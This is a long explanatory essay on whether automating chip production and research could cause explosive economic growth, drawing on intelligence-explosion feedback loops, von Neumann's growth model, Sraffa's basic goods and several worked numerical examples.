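# Automating semiconductor production: could chips drive explosive growth, and which goods can?

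## The claim and how chips are made

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon or a similar material that carries an electronic circuit. The most advanced chips hold billions of tiny switches called transistors. Every computer calculates with chips, and AI systems need enormous numbers of them to train and run models. People in the field use the word "compute" for calculating capacity, which depends on how many chips there are and how good each one is.

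Today people design the chips, build the factories and keep them running. Some economists and AI researchers have asked what would happen if machines did all of this work. The argument is that making chips without people would make compute cheaper, which would increase AI labour, the useful work done by AI systems. That labour would automate more of production, automated production would make more chips, and the cycle would repeat. If every step holds and its effect is strong enough, the economy might grow faster than any country's ever has.

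### What each link needs

Automating a chip factory makes compute cheaper only if the work of the people it replaces was a large part of the cost. Chip factories spend heavily on machinery, so their own staff's wages may matter less than the wages included in the price of the equipment, materials and energy they buy. The machines that replace people also have to cost less than the people did, and the saving has to reach the buyers of chips instead of the owner of some scarce input. If a shortage of skilled workers limits how many factories a company can run, automation could also increase the number of chips, even if it saves little on each one.

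Cheaper compute turns into more AI labour if AI systems can do useful work and if extra chips let them do more of it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives two reasons to expect that extra chips would. More chips can run more copies of the same system at once, and training with more compute produces a more capable system even when nobody improves the software. The supply of buildings and electricity for the chips also has to keep up with the number of chips.

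Getting from AI labour to automated production is harder, because AI needs robots or other machines to do physical work. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI could expand physical production, describes a stage before robots in which AI directs human workers and makes them more productive. At that stage, the number of workers still limits how fast output can grow.

More automation yields more chips only if it reaches the factory, machines, chemicals, power supply and mines that chipmaking depends on. If one of these still needs people and has no substitute, it limits the output of all the rest. Strictly, the goods involved must be able to make one another without human work, which a chip factory cannot do on its own.

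### From silicon to a finished chip

*Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), divides chip production into design, wafer production, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging.

In the design stage, engineers decide what the chip has to do, plan its architecture and check the design before manufacturing begins. A chip can have billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so designers use specialised software, called electronic design automation, and license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. Design needs little physical equipment compared with the other stages, yet it accounts for about half of the value added in the supply chain, according to an industry estimate cited by the OECD. Designers work on computers, so AI could take over this work without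 robots.

The best-known chip designers are American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, which own no chip factories. Three firms, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens's subsidiary Mentor Graphics, control about 70% of the market for chip design software, as Tung (2026) reports in *Taiwan at the Core*.

The design then goes onto photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Meanwhile, other specialists melt very pure silicon, let it cool into a single large cylindrical crystal, slice it into thin discs called wafers, and polish them.

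Fabrication takes place in a factory called a fab. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer and coat the film with photoresist, which reacts to light. A lithography machine shines light through the mask to print the pattern onto the coating. Etching removes the film wherever the coating no longer protects it. Another machine shoots atoms of other elements into chosen spots to change how well the silicon conducts. Then the fab strips off the coating and starts on the next layer. It builds the transistors first, then the copper wiring that connects them, and polishes the layers to keep them flat.

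In all, making a chip takes hundreds of sensitive operations, and small errors compound. If there are 500 steps and each leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed, only about 61% of the chips come out working. This share is called the yield, and much of the skill in running a fab goes into raising it. Fabs already use a lot of automatic equipment, but automating all of a fab's work would mean automating that skill too.

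At the end, electrical probes test the chips on the wafer to identify those that work. Machines cut up the wafer, enclose each working chip in a protective package with connections to the outside, and test it again. Advanced packaging can also join several chips into one unit. Specialist companies such as ASE and Amkor do much of this work for other companies.

The OECD's *The chip landscape* describes fabrication as the most capital-intensive step of semiconductor production, and the OECD counts nearly 90% of world capacity in five economies (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States). A few firms, such as Intel and Samsung, both design and make chips. Among foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, the Taiwanese company TSMC took 71% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Tung, who is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and argues for the island's importance,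 takes this figure from the market-research firm TrendForce. He also gives TSMC's investment for 2025 as about $41 billion, a quarter of what the whole semiconductor industry spent.

Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that a single Dutch company has a monopoly on machinery that fabs need to make leading-edge chips. That company is ASML, whose lithography machines print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Lin adds that many other inputs could become chokepoints and get far less attention.

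No region has every step of chip production on its own territory, according to interface's *Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, a primer for policymakers. An AI company can start automating its own programming alone, but no company owns the whole process of making chips. Automating it would take many firms in several countries, each guarding its know-how from the others.

### One-off gains, steady growth and explosive growth

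Chips already help to make chips. Better chips power better design tools, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and many past technologies have also fed back into their own improvement. The effect stayed modest because people still did most of the work. A feedback loop is therefore weak evidence for explosive growth by itself, and the argument depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

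A hypothetical chip industry with a capacity of 100 units could grow in three ways. In the first, automation raises its capacity by 40%, but it keeps growing at 3% a year afterwards. This is a one-off gain, which leaves the industry permanently larger without changing its growth rate. In the second, the industry's machines build more machines and increase their number by 10% every year, which is steady growth. In the third, growth is explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. The industry gets better at expanding as it gets larger, so it adds 10 units a year when it has 100 and 40 when it has 200, and its growth rate rises from 10% to 20%.

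| Year | One-off gain | Steady growth | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100, then at once 140 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 162 | 161 | 180 |
| 10 | 188 | 259 | 613 |
| 12 | 200 | 314 | 1,966 |

After five years the three industries look much alike, so an observer could not tell from a few good years of chip output which of the three was under way. By year 15 the explosive case passes a million units. No real industry could do this, because some input, such as land, energy or ore, would run short first.

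Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on how many times output doubles when every input doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call this number r in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). If r is exactly 1, growth is steady. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, the loop still exists but growth slows over time. In the explosive column above, r is 2.

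Their historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Growth sped up because more people grew more food and thought of better ways to grow it. They add that such acceleration never lasts. At some point r falls below 1 and the curve flattens.

### Three loops

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. His argument covers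 the design of the new machines but not who would make them, or with what.

Davidson and colleagues split Good's loop into three. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the better chips run more capable AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work of mining and transporting raw materials and building and running the fabs.

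The table gives their estimates, which are judgements, not measurements. Room for growth is expressed in "effective compute", which counts both hardware and software gains, so halving the calculation a program needs to get the same result counts as a doubling. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
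| Software | about 3 months, to train a new model | about 50% | about 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | many months, to bring new technology into fabs and make a stock of new chips | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | years, to build new fabs | about 80% | about 5, and 9 more with all the sun's energy |

They expect AI to take over the work in the order of the table. Software comes first because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can study and automate their own workflows. Chip research comes next because it is more varied, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and checking a result often takes a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it involves physical tasks of every kind, and robotics has advanced slowly. The earlier loops would keep running, or at least gain new room for improvement, as the later ones started.

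From this they draw three scenarios. Progress could start slowly and accelerate as the chip loops take effect. Software could instead produce a limited burst of progress, with the main acceleration coming later. Or software alone could bring a gain of a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI could then shorten the delays in chipmaking. In the first two scenarios, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion, so its timing depends largely on the chip loops.

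The estimated delay for chip technology is probably too short as a general figure. A fab can start making a new chip design within weeks, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes about a year to make as many of the new chips as already exist. A better lithography machine takes longer to have an effect because someone must first build it and install it in a fab. A reader made this point in a comment on an online copy of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, and the authors agreed. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, now write that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles lasting years, and they concentrate on software for that reason.

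These delays are counted from when AI and robots can do the work, so they can't be turned into dates without knowing when that will be. In *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, Andersson Lipcsey (2023) reviewed the literature and found no research that gave a time frame for automating computer production. The closest he found was a study of chip assembly and testing, which judged full automation to be within reach but gave no timeline.

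### Where the odds come from

The 80% for chip production is the chance that growth would accelerate if robots already ran the chip industry, not the chance that they will one day run it. Davidson and colleagues leave out regulation and other human obstacles, which they accept would lower all the figures. They present the work behind the odds as a rough note in which they have less confidence than usual.

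For software, they estimate r at about 1.2. The range, from 0.4 to 3.6, falls on both sides of the dividing line, which is why the odds are even. Newer work by Chan and colleagues is a little more favourable, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three areas of AI research, though the uncertainty is still wide.

For chip technology, they start from the historical record, in which each doubling of total hardware research effort seems to have produced roughly five doublings in the calculations a dollar buys. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of that effort, which lowers r to 3. Better chips also allow more capable models, which raises it to 6. They then reduce it to 4 because the easy improvements are made first, and somewhat further to account for experts who believe that today's chip technology is close to its physical limits. Although a figure near 4 is far above 1,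 they give this loop only a 65% chance. They evidently do not much trust the individual adjustments, and I would not treat the 4 as a measurement either.

In chip production, if robots can build robots, fabs and all the other equipment needed, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, so r equals 1. More chips would also run more AI, some of which could work on improving robots, and any improvement would raise r above 1. Scarce minerals lower r because poorer deposits take more work to exploit, but in the past innovation has more than made up for that.

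The argument's weak point is its assumption that robots can double everything chip production needs at the same time. Doubling the robots does not double the chips if the number of lithography machines or power stations stays the same. Even if everything does double together, copying alone gives only a steady growth rate. For growth to accelerate, technology has to improve, and progress tends to get harder as it goes. The argument also doesn't specify how long each doubling takes. An industry that needs 20 years to double grows by about 3.5% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive growth.

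Running several loops at once improves the odds, because their r values add up. Davidson and colleagues put the odds at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. The gain is smaller than it would be if the loops were independent. For example, if extra intelligence turns out to help little with research, all three loops would be weaker.

### How far and how fast

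Davidson and colleagues estimate how much further each factor could grow before reaching a hard limit, relying more on physics than on industry. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced roughly one jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. If that relationship held, better chips would add about two more such jumps, and larger numbers of chips would add another two to five, though the top of that range would require collecting solar energy in space.

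One reader of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* doubted the 13 orders of magnitude for software, arguing that evolution has already made early human learning very efficient. Another pointed out that the limit for chip technology is on calculations per unit of energy, whereas the cost of chips currently holds AI back. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore add gains that the 6 orders of magnitude leave out. The authors accepted this but said it changes only how the total divides between the loops. The same reader expected the third loop to look more like AI labour enlarging the whole economy than a self-contained chip industry, since energy supply at least would also have to grow. The authors agreed, which makes the production loop a much bigger undertaking than automating chip factories.

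Davidson and colleagues consider it conceivable that effective compute could one day double as fast as every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace. For chip production, they cite fruit flies as evidence. A fly grows from egg to adult in about a week and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population of flies, brains included, can double within days. They concede that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software and that general-purpose chips may take longer to make. The comparison shows that something that computes can be copied very fast, but it is weak evidence about fabs, which take years to build and depend on machines from all over the world.

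## Which goods can sustain growth on their own

Chips help to make more chips, but chipmaking also takes machines, chemicals and electricity, which chips cannot produce. Chip production can therefore keep growing only while other industries supply these inputs. Economists have long known how to calculate whether a group of goods can keep growing from its own output, and how fast.

### How fast goods can make one another

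In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), the mathematician John von Neumann set out a model he had first presented to a Princeton seminar in 1932. Goods in the model are made mainly from each other, so making one good takes some of a second, which is itself made using some of the first.

This model describes an economy as a list of recipes, each of which turns certain amounts of goods into other amounts in one unit of time. It splits longer processes into several recipes in a row, so a fab that takes three years to build would appear as a series of partly built fabs. A machine that outlasts one unit of time goes in as an input and comes out as an older machine. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model doesn't separate producers from consumers. Workers' food and other necessities count as inputs to the recipes that use their labor,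 and all remaining output goes back into production.

To find how fast such an economy can grow, take each good and divide the amount that all the recipes produce by the amount they use up. If the economy makes 300 tonnes of steel a year and uses 200, the ratio for steel is 1.5. The good with the smallest ratio sets the pace, because the economy would run out of it if everything else grew faster. Running some recipes more and others less changes the ratios, and the best mix makes the smallest ratio as large as possible. In symbols, recipe i runs at intensity xᵢ, uses up aᵢⱼ of good j and produces bᵢⱼ of it, and the economy's expansion factor is

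α = the largest achievable value, over all mixes x, of the smallest ratio Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ over all goods j.

Von Neumann proved that α has a single value for any given list of recipes, even if several mixes achieve it. An α of 1.5 means growth of 50% per period, and an α below 1 means that the economy shrinks. This maximum growth rate is also known as the von Neumann rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how fast an automated economy could grow, notes that the rate depends on the recipes and not on what the economy owns at the start. A bad starting mix only delays growth at this rate.

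Von Neumann assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output, and that labour and natural resources can expand without limit. The labour assumption is false today because a company that needs twice as many lithography engineers can't manufacture them. Full automation, in which people do none of the work behind a good, would in effect make that assumption true, but land and ore would still be limited.

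### Two machines for every chip

Suppose an economy makes only chips and machines, using the following recipes, and production uses up its inputs every period. The numbers are invented.

| To make one | Chips used up | Machines used up |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Machine | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Making 200 chips and 400 machines takes 20 + 80 = 100 chips and 80 + 120 = 200 machines. An economy that starts with 100 chips and 200 machines can therefore double both every period.

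The general method is to put the four numbers into a table, the input matrix, and find its dominant eigenvalue, λ. This is the fraction of its own output that the economy uses up when it makes goods in the proportions best suited to growth. Here λ solves (0.1 − λ)(0.3 − λ) = 0.4 × 0.2, which gives 0.5. (The other solution, −0.1, would need a negative amount of one of the goods.) *The Sraffian Economy as an Autocatalytic Set* (Vallès Codina, 2026) gives the largest possible surplus rate as 1/λ − 1. When λ is 0.5, the surplus is 100% per period, so the economy can double each period. If λ were 1, the economy could only replace what it used, and above 1 it would run down.

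Starting with 100 chips and only 100 machines delays the economy by one period. It has too few machines to use all its chips, so it can make 100 chips and 200 machines while leaving 50 of its old chips idle. From then on, it has two machines per chip and doubles every period. In von Neumann's model, the price of a good in surplus, like those idle chips, falls to zero.

A better recipe raises the growth rate. If engineers halve the machines needed per chip, from 0.4 to 0.2, λ drops to about 0.42 and growth rises from 100% to about 136% per period, then stays there. Growth becomes explosive only if the recipes keep improving.

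### Basic goods

If the economy in the example also made game consoles, making them would use chips and machines, but nobody would use consoles to make anything. In a 1960 book, the Italian economist Piero Sraffa called a good basic if it "enters directly or indirectly into the production of all commodities" (quoted by Vallès Codina). Chips and machines are basic in this example, and consoles are not. Cheaper consoles would benefit their buyers but leave the maximum growth rate at 100%, whereas cheaper machines would raise it.

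Every good used to make a basic good is also basic, because it contributes to all other goods through that one. The basic goods therefore need no produced input from outside their own group. If they also need no workers, they form a closed set, meaning a group of goods that can be made using only one another and natural resources, without human labour. Any other closed set in the same economy must contain all the basic goods.

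Few real goods are used to make everything, so the looser term "foundational good" is more practical. It means a good used to make most other goods, as well as itself, either directly or through other goods. Chips qualify because electronics control most modern machinery. But a foundational good can still be unable to grow on its own, because its growth depends on where its inputs come from.

Which goods are basic also depends on the recipes. If engineers learn to make motors without a scarce metal, the metal may stop being basic, and a closed set that needed a mine for it no longer needs one.

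Von Neumann avoided some of these complications by assuming that every recipe involves every good, at least in a tiny amount. Without that assumption, he wrote, the economy might break up into disconnected parts, and the growth rate might no longer be unique. *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* (Zalai, 2004) examines this difficulty closely. The case for self-sustaining automation depends on such a split being possible, because one part of the economy has to be able to grow faster than the rest.

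### One worker per machine

In a second economy, making each machine also takes one worker for one period, and 100 workers are available. Chipmaking still needs no labour. The next table compares the two economies, both starting with 10 chips and 20 machines. Once workers run short, the second economy keeps making 100 machines a period and puts every machine it can spare into making chips.

| Period | Chips, no workers needed | Machines, no workers needed | Chips, one worker per machine | Machines, one worker per machine |
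|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 160 | 125 | 100 |
| 4 | 160 | 320 | 175 | 100 |
| 5 | 320 | 640 | 175 | 100 |

With 100 workers, machine output can't exceed 100. Replacing those machines takes 30 of them, which leaves 70 for chipmaking. Each chip requires 0.4 machines, so chip output can't exceed 175.

Chip output more than triples just before it stops, rising from 40 to 125 in a single period, because machines that would have made more machines become free to make chips. Anyone watching only the chip factories would think growth was accelerating and could easily miss the shortage one step earlier in the supply chain.

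The direct labour content of a good is the human work done in the last factory, which is zero for these chips. The total labour content also includes the work embodied in the equipment, materials and energy. If c is the total for a chip and m is the total for a machine, then c = 0.1c + 0.4m, because a chip embodies only the labour in its inputs, and m = 1 + 0.2c + 0.3m, because a machine also needs one worker directly. Solving these equations gives about 0.73 workers per chip and 1.64 per machine.

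The total labour content of a chip, 8/11 of a worker, also explains the ceiling. Of the 175 chips, 37.5 go back into making chips and machines. That leaves 137.5 for other uses, which equals the 100 workers divided by 8/11.

Suppose the chip factory had also employed one worker for every ten chips. The total labour content would then be 0.85 workers per chip. Automating the factory completely would remove the 0.1 workers per chip employed directly, along with some of the labour embodied in the chips that chipmaking uses up. The total would fall by only 15%, to 0.73, because the rest of the labour goes into making the factory's inputs.

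Partial automation further back in the supply chain does more. If each machine needed a hundredth of a worker instead of one, the ceiling would rise a hundredfold, to 17,500 chips a period. Growth would still be limited, but the economy would double six or seven more times before reaching the ceiling. A set of goods that is almost closed could therefore change the world a great deal before its remaining need for workers limited its growth.

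### What can stay outside

An economy can keep growing without automating everything it makes. Sergio Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990; journal version 1991) showed that lasting growth needs only a "core" of capital goods made without inputs that can't be reproduced, such as land. The whole production chain behind the core must avoid these inputs, not just the final step.

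Rebelo's simplest model has capital, which people can accumulate, and land, which is fixed. Some of the capital makes new capital without land, and the rest is used with the land to make consumer goods. If a unit of capital makes A units of new capital a year and a share d wears out, capital can grow by up to A − d a year. Consumption grows more slowly than capital because the land doesn't grow. If doubling the capital used on the land raised consumer output by about 41%, for example, capital growing at 10% a year would let consumption grow at about 5%. A country with more land would consume more but grow no faster.

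Rebelo then added a second kind of capital that required land, and growth continued because the core still required no land. In another version, everything the economy made required an input in fixed supply, and growth died out even if people reinvested all they produced. An automated economy could therefore keep growing with human hairdressers and scarce city land, as long as neither was an input to the core.

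However, the core in Rebelo's model includes human skills. The model's population stays constant, but its skills can keep growing, so labour keeps pace with machinery. If people's skills can't grow that fast, AI and robots have to supply the missing labour, and the chip production loop depends on their being able to.

Strictly, no physical good belongs to the core, since every factory uses land and minerals. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of the economy below 5%. In their model of this case, long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the combined share of the inputs that can't accumulate. Today those inputs include labour, and their share is about 67%. Full automation would leave only natural resources, cutting the share to 5%. With technical progress of 1% a year, growth would rise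 from about 1.5% to 20% a year.

Without technical progress, growth in this model would eventually stop. The model also assumes that machines can keep making up for scarce resources, though Trammell and Korinek accept that resources could eventually become a tighter limit.

### Software, chips, robots, energy and machine tools

The goods most often mentioned as engines of growth all help produce more of themselves, but none can supply all of its own inputs. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut and shape metal parts, including parts for other machine tools.

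| Good | How it helps to make more of itself | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can write and test programs | chips and electricity |
| Chips | they run design tools and control fab equipment | the equipment itself, wafers, chemicals, electricity |
| Robots | they could assemble other robots | chips, motors, metals, electricity |
| Energy | it powers the factories that make generators and solar panels | the factories and their materials |
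| Machine tools | they shape parts for new machine tools | steel, motors, control chips, electricity |

If a group of goods uses up electricity but produces none, von Neumann's ratio for electricity is zero, so the expansion factor of the whole group is zero, however productive the other recipes are.

Software comes closest to sustaining growth on its own. A copy costs almost nothing, and better algorithms can get more out of existing chips, which is how the software loop works. The loop improves algorithms without adding inputs, so it can continue only as long as those improvements can make up for a fixed number of chips.

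Energy can more than replace itself in a narrower sense, because a solar panel can deliver more energy over its life than its makers used to produce it. But making another panel also requires glass, silicon and a factory.

Robots are the most convincing candidate, and *The Industrial Explosion* makes fully autonomous robot factories the second stage of its account. In *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Mookherjee and Ray (2022) list conditions that together guarantee sustained growth, one of which is that the services of robots can replicate themselves. This condition takes one equation in a model, but in practice it covers every mine, motor and chip behind the robot, so "robots that build robots" describes a closed set of goods that includes robots.

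All five goods would pass a test from chemistry, where a set of molecules is autocatalytic if each molecule has at least one member of the set that helps to form it. Vallès Codina argues that Sraffa's basic goods are such a set. The comparison is useful for picturing the network, but the test is too weak for production, because a factory stops when any essential input is missing. Even together, the five goods couldn't sustain growth on their own, because they would still lack steel, chemicals, buildings and transport, along with everything needed to produce those.

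### The limit on partial automation

According to *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), completely automating an industry that makes up a share X of the economy can multiply total output by at most 1/(1 − X). Software is about 2% of the economy, so automating all of it would add about 2% to output. Thinking work might be 30%, which gives a limit of about 1.43 times today's output. Spread over ten years, that is roughly 3.5% growth a year.

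The essay takes the rule from a model by the economist B. Jones, in which the economy needs every task and no task can replace another. If AI does 30% of the work ten times as fast as people, the total time needed falls from 1 to 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, so output rises by a factor of 1.37. Infinitely fast AI would raise output by a factor of only 1.43, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before.

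The limit grows quickly with X. Automating 90% of the work allows a tenfold increase, and automating 99% allows a hundredfold increase. Growth could be higher, according to the essay, if AI finds ideas that make the remaining industries more productive. So the rule doesn't exclude very fast growth, but most of the gain comes when automation is nearly complete.

Replying to the essay online in January 2026, a manufacturing engineer argued that the economy is a network of processes linked by the goods that pass between them, and that part of it can grow alone if it needs little from the parts that aren't growing. Making ten times as many machines, he said, does not require ten times as many lawsuits or medical appointments. He objected that the rule treats the economy as a pipeline in which every section has to widen together.

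He compared this to the industrial revolution, when factories competed with farms for workers. This competition could have set a hard limit on industry, but farm machinery freed people to leave farming. His proposed core is automated mining and manufacturing that produces its own equipment and trades for the few things it can't make.

The two views give very different results for a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units a year, 20 of them from mining and manufacturing. Under the rule, fully automating that part could raise total output to at most 125. If the automated part doubled every two years while everything else stayed at 80, total output would reach 720 after ten years, measured at the old prices. The goods that multiplied would become much cheaper, so 720 overstates the gain to consumers. That gain also depends on how easily consumers can replace other goods with the cheap ones.

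The engineer conceded that the 1/(1 − X) limit would hold at first, but said it would stop holding once enough chains of production had closed, so the disagreement is mostly about when that happens. In the chips-and-machines example, the rule is right about the remaining human work as long as each machine requires a worker, and the engineer is right once none does.

Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result by sorting work instead of goods. He calls the work that growth requires "bottleneck" work and the rest "supplementary". As computing resources expand, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows in line with compute. This supports the idea that incomplete automation need not hold back growth. But the analysis assumes that computing resources are expanding, and the open problem for chips is how to expand those resources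 without people.

### How large the closed part must be

One critic of the graph argument accepted that the economy is a network but thought it too tightly connected to divide. He argued that almost everything is within about three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire. A self-contained economy in the Australian outback would have to make nearly all such staples at competitive prices, so it would need to be at least as large as a big country's economy. At that size it would contain most industries, and the 1/(1 − X) rule would be a good approximation inside it.

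The engineer agreed that the closed part would be very big, but he expected it to be much smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. A stripped-down core could also avoid parts that are hard to automate. People still have to handle flexible wiring in car factories, but robots can bolt rigid metal conductors into place. A refrigerator factory can create insulating foam inside the cavity, so no one has to handle soft sheets.

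These examples show that designers can shorten the list of inputs, but not how short it can get. Nobody in the exchange had a list of the goods in the smallest closed set. The engineer's core is also incomplete, because he suggested buying semiconductors from outside at first. Such a core could grow only as fast as its outside supply of chips, unless designers reduced the number of chips each machine needed. Adding a leading-edge fab would remove that limit but would require one of the world's most demanding supply chains.

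Even the labour that remains might be harder to move between jobs than in the example, where the 100 workers are interchangeable. A commenter on the engineer's argument pointed out that a pilot can't become a pediatrician overnight, so an economy can run short of one kind of specialist while others are out of work.

### Who would buy the output

Von Neumann's model has no shortage of demand, because the goods made by some recipes are inputs to others. In the example, the machine makers need chips and the chip makers need machines, and both need twice as many in the next period. Demand for chips can therefore grow without households buying any.

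But the owners have to want more chip and machine factories. One commenter on the graph argument expected a core that served human wants to grow only until its raw materials were worth more elsewhere. That point might come early, because people value each extra unit of most goods less than the last. The engineer replied that companies would want to replace their old equipment with automated versions and that armies could use almost any amount of production. Demand from replacing equipment is large but temporary, while demand from military competition could last longer.

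A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* accepted that arms races or grand ideological projects could absorb unlimited output, but did not see them as a normal extension of today's economy. The reader also doubted that consumers could afford the products. That worry is partly about distribution, because whatever an economy sells is also income for someone. If machines did all the work, the income would go mainly to the owners of the machines and of scarce resources, and workers who owned neither might be unable to buy much.

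How fast the economy grows then depends on how much of their income the owners reinvest. Mookherjee and Ray's conditions for sustained growth include that at least a fraction of households have some minimum patience, or concern for descendants. The economy grows at von Neumann's rate, the upper limit, if owners reinvest everything above necessities, and more slowly if they consume more.

### Automating production without automating research

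Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth sharply even if people continued to do all the research. More machines now add little without people to run them, so sustained growth has required technology that makes workers more productive. In rich countries, that technology has raised worker productivity by about 2% a year. If machines could do any job, growth could continue without these improvements.

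In the simplest case, output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B their respective productivity. Here, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the workers' contribution has become negligible, owners reinvest a share s of output, and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the number of machines grows at a rate of sA − d a year.

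If A is 0.5, the economy reinvests 40% of its output, and 5% of its machines wear out each year, it grows 15% a year and doubles about every five years. If A is 0.1, the same economy loses 1% of its machines each year. Full automation therefore isn't enough for fast growth. The machines also have to reproduce quickly, so the key measure is a sector's payback time, the time its capital takes to replace itself.

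Growth in this model is steady as long as A stays the same, and explosive if research keeps raising it. In Trammell and Korinek's example of explosive growth, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect, because people still have to produce the goods. Trammell and Korinek use a standard model with an economy-wide estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In this model, automating research would raise the long-run rate of technical progress from a third of the population growth rate to a half, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grew by 1% a year. Progress could be much faster at first, as AI researchers multiplied, and they might find ways to automate production during that period. Some industries also have far higher returns to research than the average, so automated research could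 have a much larger effect than this estimate suggests.

The review also covers a case close to Rebelo's, in which machines can make machines but people still help to make consumer goods. Because the number of workers is fixed, consumption keeps growing quickly only if machines can substitute for them well enough. Otherwise, the machines multiply while consumption rises slowly. Trammell and Korinek treat the version with fast-growing consumption as a special case, and expect that machines able to drive rapid growth would replace labour more generally.

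They see little sign of such growth so far. In work still in progress, one of them examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little evidence that machines are driving a growth explosion. This is expected while those supply chains still depend on people, and it is weak evidence about what would happen if they no longer did.

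## Better chips: automating research and design

In the chips-and-machines economy, growth stays steady unless technology keeps improving. The chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips and then runs on them, could supply those improvements.

But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so the loop accelerates only if AI labour grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out when that happens for chip research and three other kinds of work at the same time. The condition is easier to follow if we start with a single technology.

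### One technology that gets harder to improve

Let H be the quality of chips, meaning the number of calculations a dollar buys. A common way to write its growth rate is

growth rate of H = c × R × H^(−β)

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. If β were zero, a fixed team of researchers could improve chips by the same percentage every year for ever. If β is 0.2, chips that are ten times better are about 1.6 times as hard to improve by a further 1%, because 10 to the power of 0.2 is 1.58. If β is 1, they are ten times as hard to improve.

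A permanent 1% increase in research effort eventually makes chips about 1/β percent better than they would otherwise have been, which is 5% when β is 0.2. This is the same ratio as the five doublings of chip quality per doubling of research that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill used as the starting point for their estimate of this loop.

If AI does a share f of the research tasks and a fixed number of people do the rest, the standard assumption is that doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by 2^f. If the number of chips stays the same, AI labour grows in line with chip quality, so the growth rate of H is proportional to H^(f − β). Progress speeds up if f is larger than β and slows down if f is smaller. The table shows how the pace of progress changes once chips are ten times better, with β at 0.2.

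| Share of research done by AI | Research effort | Difficulty | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 1.26 | × 1.58 | × 0.79 |
| 20% | × 1.58 | × 1.58 | × 1.00 |
| 30% | × 2.00 | × 1.58 | × 1.26 |
| 100% | × 10 | × 1.58 | × 6.3 |

With β at 1, even complete automation would only keep the pace constant. With β at 3, progress would slow down whatever AI did.

### Two technologies that help each other

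The amount of AI labour also depends on software. If better algorithms let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, chip research benefits as much as it would from doubling the chips' quality. In turn, better chips run more AI researchers who can work on software.

Suppose that β is 1 for software and AI does half of the software research. An extra 1% of AI labour then makes software 0.5% better, which is equivalent to another 0.5% of AI labour. That makes software a further 0.25% better, and so on, until the total gain, including the initial 1%, levels off at 2%. Suppose also that β is 0.2 for chips and AI does 12% of the chip research. An extra 1% of AI labour then makes chips 0.6% better, then a further 0.36%, and the total levels off at 2.5%. Neither technology can sustain acceleration alone, because the gains shrink with each round.

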